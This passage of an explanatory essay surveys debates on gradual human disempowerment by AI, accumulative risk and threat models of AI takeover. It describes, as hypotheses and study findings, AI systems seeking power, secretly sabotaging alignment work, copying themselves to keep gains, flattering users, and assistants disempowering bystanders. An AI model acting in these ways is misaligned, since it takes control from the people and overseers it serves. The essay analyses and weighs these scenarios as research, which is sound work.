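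Some who make this argument still give high probabilities. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50% chance, in addition to other dangers from AI, that humanity would gradually give up control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He expected that in most such cases the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. Both men's figures are personal judgements, not calculations from the likelihood of each step.

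## The case that small harms could accumulate into collapse

The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a visible crash. Other writers think small harms would weaken society for years, until a shock it could once have survived brought it down. The collapse itself might take only weeks.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that a series of less severe disruptions would gradually weaken society until a triggering event caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. This kind of collapse could happen even if no single AI system were powerful enough to threaten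 humanity.

Other authors use Kasirzadeh's terms differently. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls gradual disempowerment "accumulative", although her definition requires a collapse. Grey and Segerie also call it accumulative, and they call a slow build-up of weakness followed by a rapid collapse "decisive", because an identifiable incident sets off the collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses "accumulative" for risk that develops through people's repeated everyday use of AI.

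The signs of danger would differ between gradual disempowerment and collapse. During gradual disempowerment, incomes and public services might improve for decades. If accumulating harms were weakening society, each crisis should do more damage than the last or take longer to repair.

### How society loses its resilience

Kasirzadeh bases her argument on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. She describes four stages. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a software bug in one AI model. It then spreads to other systems that depend on the model. The effects grow, either because each system builds on the errors of the one before or because the effects return to their source and start again. Finally, the whole system passes a critical threshold and changes abruptly. Power grids and financial markets have already failed in roughly this way, when one broken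 component or trading error set off many others.

A society can survive a shock at one time and be destroyed by an equal shock later, if small harms have weakened it in between. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. Each year small harms remove 4 units and repairs restore 3. Every ten years a shock hits, and only a society with at least 45 units can survive it. The society survives the first five shocks, when it has 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 units, but collapses at the sixth, when it has 40. Anyone who judged its strength by the number of shocks it had survived would have been most confident just before the sixth.

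If repairs restored 4 units a year instead, resilience would stay at 100 and a shock of this size would never be fatal. The accumulative hypothesis therefore holds only if harms outpace repairs for a long time. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she assumes the overall decline rather than demonstrating it. Engineers already patch software, banks refund victims of fraud, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly criticises scenarios that ignore how technological progress is embedded in society. Kasirzadeh expects repairs to fall behind because the harms also damage the capacity to repair. For example, a health ministry can't correct a dangerous rumour once people have stopped believing the ministry.

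### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its components. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost every daily activity.

| Component | Conditions in 2040 |
|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | AI assistants adapt propaganda to each person, and fake content makes rational public debate nearly impossible |
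| **I**nsecurity | Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids; laboratories with little expertise design deadly pathogens; people can't tell genuine records and messages from fakes |
| **S**urveillance and eroded **T**rust | Democracies and dictatorships both monitor their citizens, who change their behaviour because somebody might be watching |
| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy |
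| **R**ights infringement | AI systems single out some groups for unfair scrutiny, and people are afraid to express dissent |

Each of these problems can make the others worse. Propagandists could use data stolen from household devices to adapt their messages. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. People who are afraid to speak are less likely to expose abuses of their rights. Mass unemployment creates a need for a basic income, but political deadlock and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes prevent governments from providing an adequate one.

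In one scenario, the collapse begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

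The scenario shows how the harms interact better than it supports the rest of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the scenario's attack blacks out three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. She also doesn't establish that the collapse would be permanent, only that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse is a real possibility. The pathogens might do the most to make it permanent, but the final sequence doesn't include them.

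She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody would rebuild. Connections between countries also helped the world recover from the pandemic, because vaccines and research crossed borders.

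### Boring apocalypses

Kasirzadeh's argument about AI has a more general predecessor, which Liu, Lauta and Maas first presented at a Cambridge conference in 2016. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024), they argue that researchers have concentrated on spectacular events that could end humanity directly and have neglected slower, more complex routes to the same outcome. They borrow three concepts from the study of disasters. A hazard is the external source of danger, such as an earthquake. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes people more likely to succumb to it, such as badly constructed buildings. Exposure is the point of contact between the two, such as the location of those buildings in an earthquake zone.

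They summarise the relationship as

$$\text{existential risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for forecasters and effective altruists, says such formulas are a reminder that a catastrophe has several causes and that people can intervene in any of them. He warns against plugging numbers into the formulas. Vulnerability and exposure would matter little if the hazard were extreme enough, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth. But Liu and colleagues argue that an ordinary hazard could also have an existential outcome if society were vulnerable and exposed enough.

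They sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are inherent in being human, such as the need for food and air. Others exist because people failed to build a defence, for example against asteroids, or because they built something fragile, such as a food supply that relies on a few staple crops. Governments maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose. A country that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter its enemies. Better information wouldn't remove this weakness, because the government already knows about it.

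Solving one problem can also create another. AI surveillance might catch someone planning to release a pathogen, but the same system could help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It could also reveal the positions of hidden nuclear weapons, so their owners would no longer trust them to survive a first strike. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a world that has dealt with each well-known hazard might seem safe when it is not.

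Cooke draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why complicated systems are prone to large accidents. In Perrow's theory of normal accidents, the parts of such a system interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and they are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Spare capacity and delays between the parts can contain a failure, but they usually cost money, and every added safeguard makes the system more complex.

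These dangers may also be unattractive to study. In *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019), the lawyer Karin Kuhlemann contrasts "sexy" and "unsexy" catastrophic risks. As Cooke summarises her argument, sexy risks start suddenly, involve impressive technology and belong to a clear academic field, as asteroids belong to astronomy. Unsexy ones build up gradually, cut across many fields and result mainly from ordinary human behaviour. People get used to each small deterioration and come to see it as normal. Kuhlemann thinks some unsexy risks may be far more urgent than the sexy ones. But neglect alone doesn't show that a risk is urgent, since people also neglect small dangers.

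### Climate change

Climate change builds up gradually, in the way both arguments describe. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of about 2.8°C by the end of the century under existing policies. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thought the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress in controlling emissions and a better understanding of the climate had made extreme warming look less likely.

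Warming of 2.8°C would do enormous harm but would still leave large areas where people could live and grow food. The case for treating it as an existential danger therefore depends mainly on indirect effects. Beard, Holt and colleagues set out to evaluate both direct and indirect effects in *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk*. For example, droughts might ruin harvests in several major exporting countries in the same year. Governments might then ban food exports, as Russia did with grain after the drought of 2010. Importing countries would face hunger and unrest, and some might go to war. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues describe the general pattern in *Global systemic risk*, where slow stresses reduce the world's resilience and local shocks then spread.

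Most versions of this story end in a terrible but recoverable loss. The loss could become permanent if warming went far beyond current projections and left too little farmland anywhere, or if a war over food became a nuclear war from which nobody recovered. The changed climate might also prevent survivors from rebuilding, and they couldn't wait for it to end because much of the warming would last for thousands of years. However, people have farmed in a very wide range of climates.

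Liu and colleagues mention a vulnerability that comes closest to a slow build-up with a sudden end. Governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while greenhouse gases continued to accumulate. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the spraying would have to continue. If a war or pandemic stopped it for long enough, decades of suppressed warming could arrive within a few years, when society was least able to cope. Even this might not be terminal, but it would combine two disasters that people might have survived separately.

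### Falling birth rates

Kuhlemann's main example of a neglected risk is overpopulation, and Liu and colleagues list social norms that favour high fertility among humanity's vulnerabilities. Some people now worry about population decline instead. In 2024, the UN estimated the world average at about 2.3 children per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, and projected that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and South Korea had about 0.75 in 2024.

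If the world's average fertility rate settled at 1.5 births per woman, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. With thirty years between generations, the population would halve roughly every sixty years and fall from 10 billion to 10 million in a little over 600 years. At South Korea's fertility rate, the same decline would take about 200 years.

The low rate would have to persist in nearly every community for all that time. Suppose 99% of people have 1.5 children per woman, 1% have 3, and all children follow their parents' example. The second group's size relative to the first doubles every generation, so it becomes the majority after seven generations, or about 210 years. By then the total population has fallen to about a fifth of its original size and is about to grow again. In reality many children don't follow their parents' example, which would delay the recovery.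 Humanity would go extinct only if this happened so often that no high-fertility group could last.

A shrinking population could also cause permanent stagnation. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones models a population decline that leaves fewer and fewer researchers, until knowledge and living standards stop rising while the population keeps shrinking. The stagnation would be permanent only if people never had more children and machines never took over enough of the research.

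Falling birth rates are weaker evidence for an abrupt collapse than climate change is, because societies would have generations to change course and no known physical process would prevent a later recovery. An ageing country might still find it harder to staff its hospitals, repair its power grid or fight a war, so low fertility could make another catastrophe worse without being one itself.

### Is it a risk or a risk factor?

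In an interview with Ord about *The Precipice*, the Los Angeles Review of Books describes risk factors as conditions that won't end humanity but could make it much more vulnerable to the threats that might. Ord's main example is war between great powers, which could encourage countries to build more dangerous weapons and discourage them from cooperating.

Cooke gives an example where the distinction is hard to draw. Climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation drive a group of eco-terrorists to engineer several diseases and release them at airports. The diseases kill everyone, largely because badly run governments respond too slowly. Calling this "extinction from synthetic biology" would leave out most of the causes, so many researchers prefer to ask how much something contributes to the total risk rather than whether it is an extinction risk.

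A risk factor can contribute more to total existential risk than a direct risk does. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% if governments cooperate well and 3% if they don't. If there is an even chance that cooperation will break down, the total risk is 2%. Guaranteeing cooperation would cut it to 1%. That would reduce the risk ten times as much as eliminating an asteroid risk of 0.1%, though it might also be much harder.

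But contributions of this kind can't be added together like separate risks. In Cooke's example, preventing the misinformation might have saved humanity, and so might a competent government response. If we credit each with all the lives saved, we count the same catastrophe twice. Adding climate change, inequality and misinformation to a list of existential risks could therefore exaggerate the total risk.

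One way to tell a risk from a risk factor is to imagine the same process without any further catastrophe. In the perfect storm scenario, if no large war followed the blackouts, engineers would probably restore power and some governments would survive. On that reading, the accumulated harms are mainly a risk factor for war. Kasirzadeh could reply that the harms would also destroy people's ability to make repairs, so collapse would not require a war. Her hypothesis would then describe an existential risk in its own right, but it would need evidence that this ability could be lost worldwide and permanently.

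### Can anyone identify the threshold in time?

Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the critical threshold lies. She leaves that to later research, which she suggests could combine historical trends, expert judgement, computer simulations and continuous monitoring. She responds to the objection that her model is too complex to be useful by saying that the complexity is real and that monitoring could show where society is most sensitive. But the people doing the monitoring would need to know what to measure.

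Ecologists and climate scientists have a possible answer. Marten Scheffer and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), explain that some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. The disturbances then begin to overlap, and the system fluctuates more widely. If a fraction φ of each disturbance remains when the next one arrives, and new disturbances have variance σ², the variance of the whole system is

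$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

The variance is about 1.3 times σ² when half of each disturbance remains, about 5 times when 90% remains, and about 50 times when 99% remains. Researchers might apply the method to a society by tracking how long cities take to restore power after storms, or how long public trust takes to return after a scandal.

The method works best for a system that changes slowly, has long records and keeps the same basic structure. A society adopting AI may meet none of these conditions. A large enough shock can also push a system into collapse before it reaches the threshold, with no warning in the data. And researchers can't test the method on earlier collapses of a global civilisation, because there have been none.

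*The need for a new narrative in an era of systemic existential threats*, from the United Nations disaster agency (UNDRR), argues that formal risk assessment is poorly suited to dangers of this kind. It suggests precaution and fixed limits as alternatives. For example, governments could require a minimum stock of food or spare transformers without knowing how many failures would cause a collapse. Regulators already require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, although nobody can predict the loss that will start the next financial crisis. Such limits can be set without finding the threshold, but people still have to decide how large a safety margin is worth paying for, and each year without a collapse makes a large margin harder to defend.

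## Whether aligned AI would prevent gradual disempowerment

Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" involves AI systems that fail or that criminals exploit, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. If they are right, solving the alignment problem could prevent an AI takeover and still leave humanity disempowered.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes based on a couple of days' reading. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in power. He considers a world where AI is aligned and all humans still lose their influence coherent, but guesses it is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes. He makes a partial exception for AI that is somewhat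 misaligned but doesn't seek power.

### Who receives the income

Davidson accepts that human wages will disappear but argues that people would still own the companies. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. If they do earn wages, competition should keep their pay close to their running costs, because anyone can create more AI workers by adding computers. The AI workers would then have nothing to save. If they somehow earned much more, governments could tax over half of their income and give the money to people.

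Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own property. An investor who lets an AI system make as much money as it can for her, without ever checking its work, is at no disadvantage to a rival. On this view, automation moves income from workers to owners. Few people own much capital, so the result could be extreme inequality, but some humans would remain very powerful. To include everyone else, Davidson suggests the state could tax AI, give each person a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns.

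In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that property rights exist only because a state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. David Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings now can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Without wages, everyone is in the pensioner's position, and the state that protects their property no longer needs their work. Davidson's investment fund has the same weakness, since a later government could repeal the law that created it.

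This is a good reply on behalf of ordinary citizens, but it is less convincing for rich owners with friends in government, who would have the motive and the means to keep property rights in force.

Another objection is that AI workers might save after all. Competition pushes down companies' profits too, yet some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and build a lasting advantage. AI businesses might do the same, and could avoid tax by presenting their consumption as investment. Davidson conceded that this could shift the economy towards what AI systems prefer, even if nobody paid them wages.

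### Who decides what people want

AI might produce most films, songs and news, but Davidson expects people to keep choosing what to buy. Even if machines could spread an ideology that urged humans to die out, he thinks it would sell badly, because people have a strong instinct to live and would be very wealthy. He expects some people to fall for addictive or manipulative material, but they would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were thriving.

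Kulveit objects that economists usually take people's preferences as given, although culture largely creates them. He argues that whoever produces most of the culture therefore also shapes what its customers want. He doesn't think money protects anyone from this. For example, he believes that a group of anonymous Twitter accounts run from India and Pakistan influences what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

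Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. Duvenaud pointed out that people already own the companies that make clickbait. He told 80,000 Hours that many viewers regret watching it and its producers know what they are making, but that any producer who switches to something more educational loses viewers. Giving each producer an aligned AI system would not change what the market rewards.

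The clickbait example shows that people can own an industry without getting the results they want from it. But Davidson's argument can still hold if culture gets much worse, as long as people want to stay alive and keep their property. Removing those wishes would take a far more radical change than anything clickbait has caused. Davidson adds that culture often changes radically because an older generation dies, and he doesn't expect older generations to die off in a world with very advanced AI. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that old people usually lose their cultural influence long before they die.

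### The people in charge

Davidson agrees that a state might neglect citizens whose work it doesn't need, but he finds it much harder to see how the leaders would lose power too. A few countries and companies would dominate AI, and perhaps dozens of people would control them. If alignment were solved, truthful and superhuman AI advisers could warn these people about what was coming. The group would be small enough to make a deal, and its members would interact repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke it. At worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and afterwards control whatever the delegates had won.

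This argument shows that aligned AI would protect only the leaders, which is alarming in its own right. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that if a few people had a near-monopoly on aligned AI, they could take control of humanity in whatever way they preferred.

Kulveit thinks Davidson misunderstands how institutions work. In his view, a president or chief executive often serves the organisation more than they control it. He expects a government's AI to be aligned to the government as an institution, with officials approving its decisions but having little real say. The alternative, AI loyal to the president personally, would turn a republic into a dictatorship, so both the state and its citizens would resist it.

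Davidson asked why the leaders wouldn't notice the first of these developments and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI aligned to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's account needs a better answer to both questions, though it does reveal a trade-off. An obvious safeguard against an AI-enabled coup is to make government AI obey the institution and its laws instead of any one person, but Kulveit fears this would leave no human in charge.

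### Asking an AI adviser

A commenter on the original paper made a related argument about AI that serves each user well. People could ask it what would happen under different ways of running a company or government. Shareholders, directors and voters could then reject any option that it predicted would leave humans without power. They wouldn't need to cooperate or care about humanity, because each would have a selfish reason to keep their own power. A few organisations might still escape human control, but courts and other organisations could use good AI advice to act against them.

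The commenter accepts that some people might deceive others to seize power, but he finds it implausible that very powerful people would never ask for advice before the organisations they run had deluded them.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good AI advice is the biggest reason for hope, but he gave two reasons why it might not be enough. First, people can all see a war coming and still fail to prevent it. Second, governments may not let the public have AI that is fully on its side. Almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't help people build bombs, but a government might also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest, leaving citizens with what Duvenaud calls "hobbled civilian versions".

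Kulveit imagines what such a version would say to a worried citizen. It would politely confirm that the citizen is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. It would then explain that the law prevents it from advising on destabilising the government, and offer mental health advice instead.

These restrictions would do most harm to people who have no say in them, since the officials who write the rules could presumably keep an unrestricted adviser for themselves. The objection therefore gives ordinary citizens good reason to worry, but by itself it only supports the prediction that power will become concentrated, which Davidson already expects.

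### Bad bargains

David Krueger, another of Kulveit's co-authors, thinks leaders might give up power knowingly. A ruler might agree to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then give an AI system unrestricted control of everything he had. If enough rulers agreed, those who refused might lose to them long before the hundred years were over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that systems that don't prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if a system is aligned.

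Davidson objected that the ruler would need such a bargain only if the AI was misaligned, since an aligned system could take over the work and still represent his interests after the hundred years. Krueger replied that people sacrifice the long term for the short term anyway, and that more powerful technology would make this worse. But he is mainly concerned that safe AI will be slower or more expensive than unsafe AI, so developers who know how to align their systems might still not do it because their competitors didn't.

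Krueger illustrates the problem with two teams, each made up of humans and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but requires that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, Krueger expects it to be Team A, whose humans will no longer be in control.

The commenter who proposed asking AI for advice thinks this exaggerates what Team B gives up. If alignment is solved, B's AI can compete just as hard as A's and let its humans decide how to use whatever it wins. Keeping them alive would take very few resources, so B would have almost an even chance of winning.

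If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on it. In the commenter's example, B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. It stops for a month to work on alignment, which gives it a 50% chance of success. B now comes first only if it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning with aligned AI is

$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$$

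The month's delay and the chance of failure have cut B's chance of success from a half to a sixth, but B takes this loss only once. The commenter suspects that the real disagreement with Krueger is over whether the loss recurs, since Krueger expects safety to remain a disadvantage. If every new generation of AI needed another long delay, careful developers would keep falling behind, and Krueger's pessimism would be much easier to justify.

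### A household that lives on its investments

A hypothetical household shows where the two accounts differ. It has $1 million in investments when its last wages stop, and it spends $50,000 a year. An honest and highly capable AI adviser manages the money. The economy is growing so fast that investors who can buy any asset earn 20% a year, and the world's total wealth grows at the same rate.

In Davidson's account, the adviser earns 20% a year as well. After twenty years the household has about $29 million. Spending has reduced its share of the world's wealth by about a quarter, but the share will hardly fall further, since the $50,000 it spends each year is now a tiny part of its income. The household does no work and may not understand the companies it owns, yet it is rich and still has some economic influence.

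In the other account, the adviser is just as honest, but the law keeps small investors out of the fastest-growing companies. Duvenaud noted in his reply to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If this restriction reduces the return to 15%, the household has about $11 million after twenty years. It is much richer than before, but its share of the world's wealth has fallen by about 70%, and after forty years by 88%.

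Other things could go wrong that the adviser can't prevent. The government might confiscate the investments, and nobody in the household could find a job to replace the lost income. Or the children might grow up believing that AI systems deserve the money more than they do. If they told the adviser to give it away, one that did what its users wanted would obey.

Somebody else gains the share that the household loses. One commenter pointed out that investment restrictions apply to AI systems at least as strongly as to people, so the winners would probably be the humans who are allowed to invest, with AI to help them. Davidson agrees, and takes this as a reason to expect economic power to concentrate. Duvenaud replied that AI systems inside the successful companies could copy themselves and expand very quickly. That would disempower the human insiders too, but only if those systems kept the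 gains, and an aligned system would not keep gains that its owners wanted.

### Three readings of "aligned"

Part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "misalignment". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as an AI system's tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to whole societies, so they can call a society misaligned even if every AI system in it follows its instructions.

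In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit distinguished AI that does what its developer approves of from AI that does what humanity would want on reflection. The argument about advisers depends on a meaning of "aligned" between these two, in which AI serves each of its users.

| What an aligned AI system does | What follows for gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Does what its developer wants and approves, and handles conflicts between those wishes tolerably well | It remains possible, because developers may want profit or national power |
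| Serves each user well | It becomes much less likely for anyone who has a capable adviser and enough power to act on the advice; others may still lose |
| Carries out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer | It is ruled out almost by definition, unless humanity would choose it |

Kulveit agrees with Davidson about the last reading but not the first. Davidson answered that even under the first reading, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Clearer definitions would therefore narrow their disagreement but not end it. Krueger adds that he doesn't think any current system is aligned, so the claim that the danger depends on misalignment offers little comfort.

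Another problem for the middle reading is that serving one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated environments where an AI assistant helped a single user while a bystander was present. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants were not always more harmful. The effect of the objective also gives Davidson some support, since it suggests that a better objective could reduce the harm. The simulations are also far simpler than an economy, where the bystander might have her own AI assistant.

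### AI that is almost aligned

Davidson takes gradual disempowerment most seriously when AI does well on tasks that people can check, doesn't seek power, and still fails to serve people's deeper interests. He doubts this would last, because millions of superhuman AI systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, could spend years working on alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The problem could last if the systems pursued only high scores and neither helped nor hindered the research, but he thinks people would probably notice.

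He then made the best case he could against his own view and found it more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, roughly twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Truthful AI makes the companies look bad, so they stop offering it on awkward subjects, and eventually even their own staff and owners don't have it. A small minority still wants the truth and keeps its wealth, but it owns less than 1% of all wealth and is outvoted on how to use the rest.

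This can happen even if researchers have solved the technical problem, because hardly anyone wants the solution. This version best fits Kulveit's claim that individually obedient AI is not enough. Davidson still considers it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and he thinks this honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to keep a truthful model for their own use.

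### What evidence would favour each side

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mainly makes. A rise in the last two would be weak evidence against Davidson, who expects people to delegate nearly everything and thinks this could be good if AI is well aligned. Stronger evidence would come from finding out who receives the profits and what happens when an owner or minister overrules the AI. If the profits still reach people and the system changes course, people haven't yet lost control by delegating.

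Davidson's view would gain support if small investors with AI advisers kept pace with large ones, if companies made money from AI that told customers unwelcome truths, and if aligning each new generation of systems became cheaper. Kulveit's view would gain support if governments banned AI from giving effective political advice, or if safe systems kept losing customers to less safe ones. Most of these findings would also be consistent with a few people ending up with all the power. To show that everyone is losing influence, researchers would need cases in which even the richest owners and the most senior officials understood what was happening, wanted to stop it and could not.

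Smaller tests are possible sooner. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI chatbots in practice, describes one way individual use could lead to gradual disempowerment. Teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from the work of people alone, yet outcompete them by being faster or more capable. Researchers could give both kinds of team the same assignment, such as drafting a housing policy, and ask the people involved some weeks later which result they agreed with.

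## Whether people would notice a gradual loss and reverse it

People would have years to respond to a gradual loss of influence, but a response might not seem necessary in any particular year. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could also damage the mechanisms societies usually use to correct their mistakes. Critics find it hard to believe that billions of people would lose control of their livelihoods and governments without resisting.

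Governments attend to emergencies first, which is one reason to doubt that they would reverse a gradual loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical world around 2049 in which officials rush to help industries on the verge of collapse but do nothing about the slow decline of people's role in the economy, because it never becomes a crisis. The scenario has no data behind it, but it fits a familiar pattern in which a government may rescue a failing bank in a weekend yet leave a pension shortfall unaddressed for thirty years.

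Individuals can also keep adjusting their expectations. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, the economist Dani Rodrik recalls taking comfort in the idea that AI would do the work while people supplied the imagination. Then his chatbot began suggesting questions he hadn't asked and better ways to frame the ones he had. His change of mind was reasonable, but a person who makes many such adjustments may never reach the point where they had meant to stop. Since AI's benefits are immediate, the essay concludes that people will need to set limits deliberately.

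People would also have to act while they still had some leverage. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. If people noticed the problem ten years later, they might understand it better but be less able to do anything about it.

### Where is the resistance?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out much of what societies do when a new technology threatens people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he focuses on the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Both contain plenty of positive feedback, in which a change strengthens itself, but he finds no negative feedback, which would slow the change down. Kulveit and colleagues mention protest, but mainly to explain how automated security forces could prevent it.

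He attributes the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. There are many historical counterexamples. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People have gone on hunger strike against AI development, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did.

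Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events:

| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | People respond to what they believe is happening, and their response can make it happen | Customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money, and it fails |
| Mobilisation and countermobilisation | Shared grievances turn into organised movements, which provoke opposing ones | "Anti-AI radicals" against "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the AI industry |
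| Path dependence and lock-in | An early choice becomes expensive to undo | Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846 |
| Divergence between countries | Different laws and institutions lead to different speeds and outcomes | Stricter AI rules in the European Union than in the United States |
| Attachment and reactance | People bond with AI companions, or rebel when they feel that AI restricts their freedom | Children who became attached to home robots within days |

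These mechanisms make a smooth, worldwide loss of human control less likely, but not all of them help people keep control. Lock-in would make AI harder to remove, and people who loved their AI companions might defend them against restrictions. Jedlička says the outcome of a conflict over AI is impossible to know in advance.

His historical cases also include defeats. Parliament made breaking textile machines punishable by death in 1812, and the machines spread anyway. But Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. They had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. If resistance depends on this kind of leverage, people would have to organise before automation had gone very far, when many of them might not yet have lost anything.

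### A rupture caused by expectation

Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a threshold beyond which AI would improve so fast that it transformed the world. Jedlička's "social singularity" is a rupture in society caused by people expecting that threshold. The rupture could happen before AI reaches the threshold, and could even prevent AI from reaching it.

Suppose most people come to believe that AI will take their jobs within five years. Unions call strikes, investors sell their shares, and voters elect a government that closes the largest data centres. AI development has then changed course because of a forecast, which may now turn out false. Protests and regulatory delays count as a social singularity only if they become strong enough to redirect AI's development, use or regulation. The same expectation could also speed up AI development, for instance if two rival governments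 each feared that the other would develop the technology first.

Such a rupture would be hard to predict. Jedlička cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who illustrated social thresholds with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot whatever the others do, a second will join if one person is already rioting, a third if two are, and so on. The first person starts, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person is replaced by someone who waits until two others have started, the first person riots alone. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so a survey of public attitudes to AI might not distinguish a society on the verge of revolt from one that will stay quiet.

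Jedlička thinks events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time until unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere. An uprising might restore human control. If the authorities crushed it, they might strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. A loss that began gradually and peacefully could therefore end suddenly and violently, which matters for how catastrophes are classified.

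The classification of such a case depends on when the last real chance to reverse the loss disappeared. If the uprising could have succeeded, that chance was lost in the days when the authorities crushed it, and the catastrophe was sudden and violent even though it took decades to prepare. If automated police had already made success impossible, the point of no return came before the violence. People at the time might not be able to tell which was true until they had tried to revolt.

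### Kings who kept their titles

In his exchange with Tom Davidson, Kulveit compared humanity's possible future to the history of the British monarchy. The government still acts in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the crown in about the thirteenth century, when kings had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money. Today the king has no real say in taxes or how the money is spent. Humans might likewise remain the official owners and rulers of a world that AI systems ran.

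Another participant objected that kings lost much of this power through bloodshed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649. James II lost his throne in 1688 to a successor who accepted limits on royal power. In France, Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining power more peacefully, but they had seen what could happen to those who refused. On this reading, AI would take over some countries violently and others would then surrender, which is much closer to the traditional takeover story.

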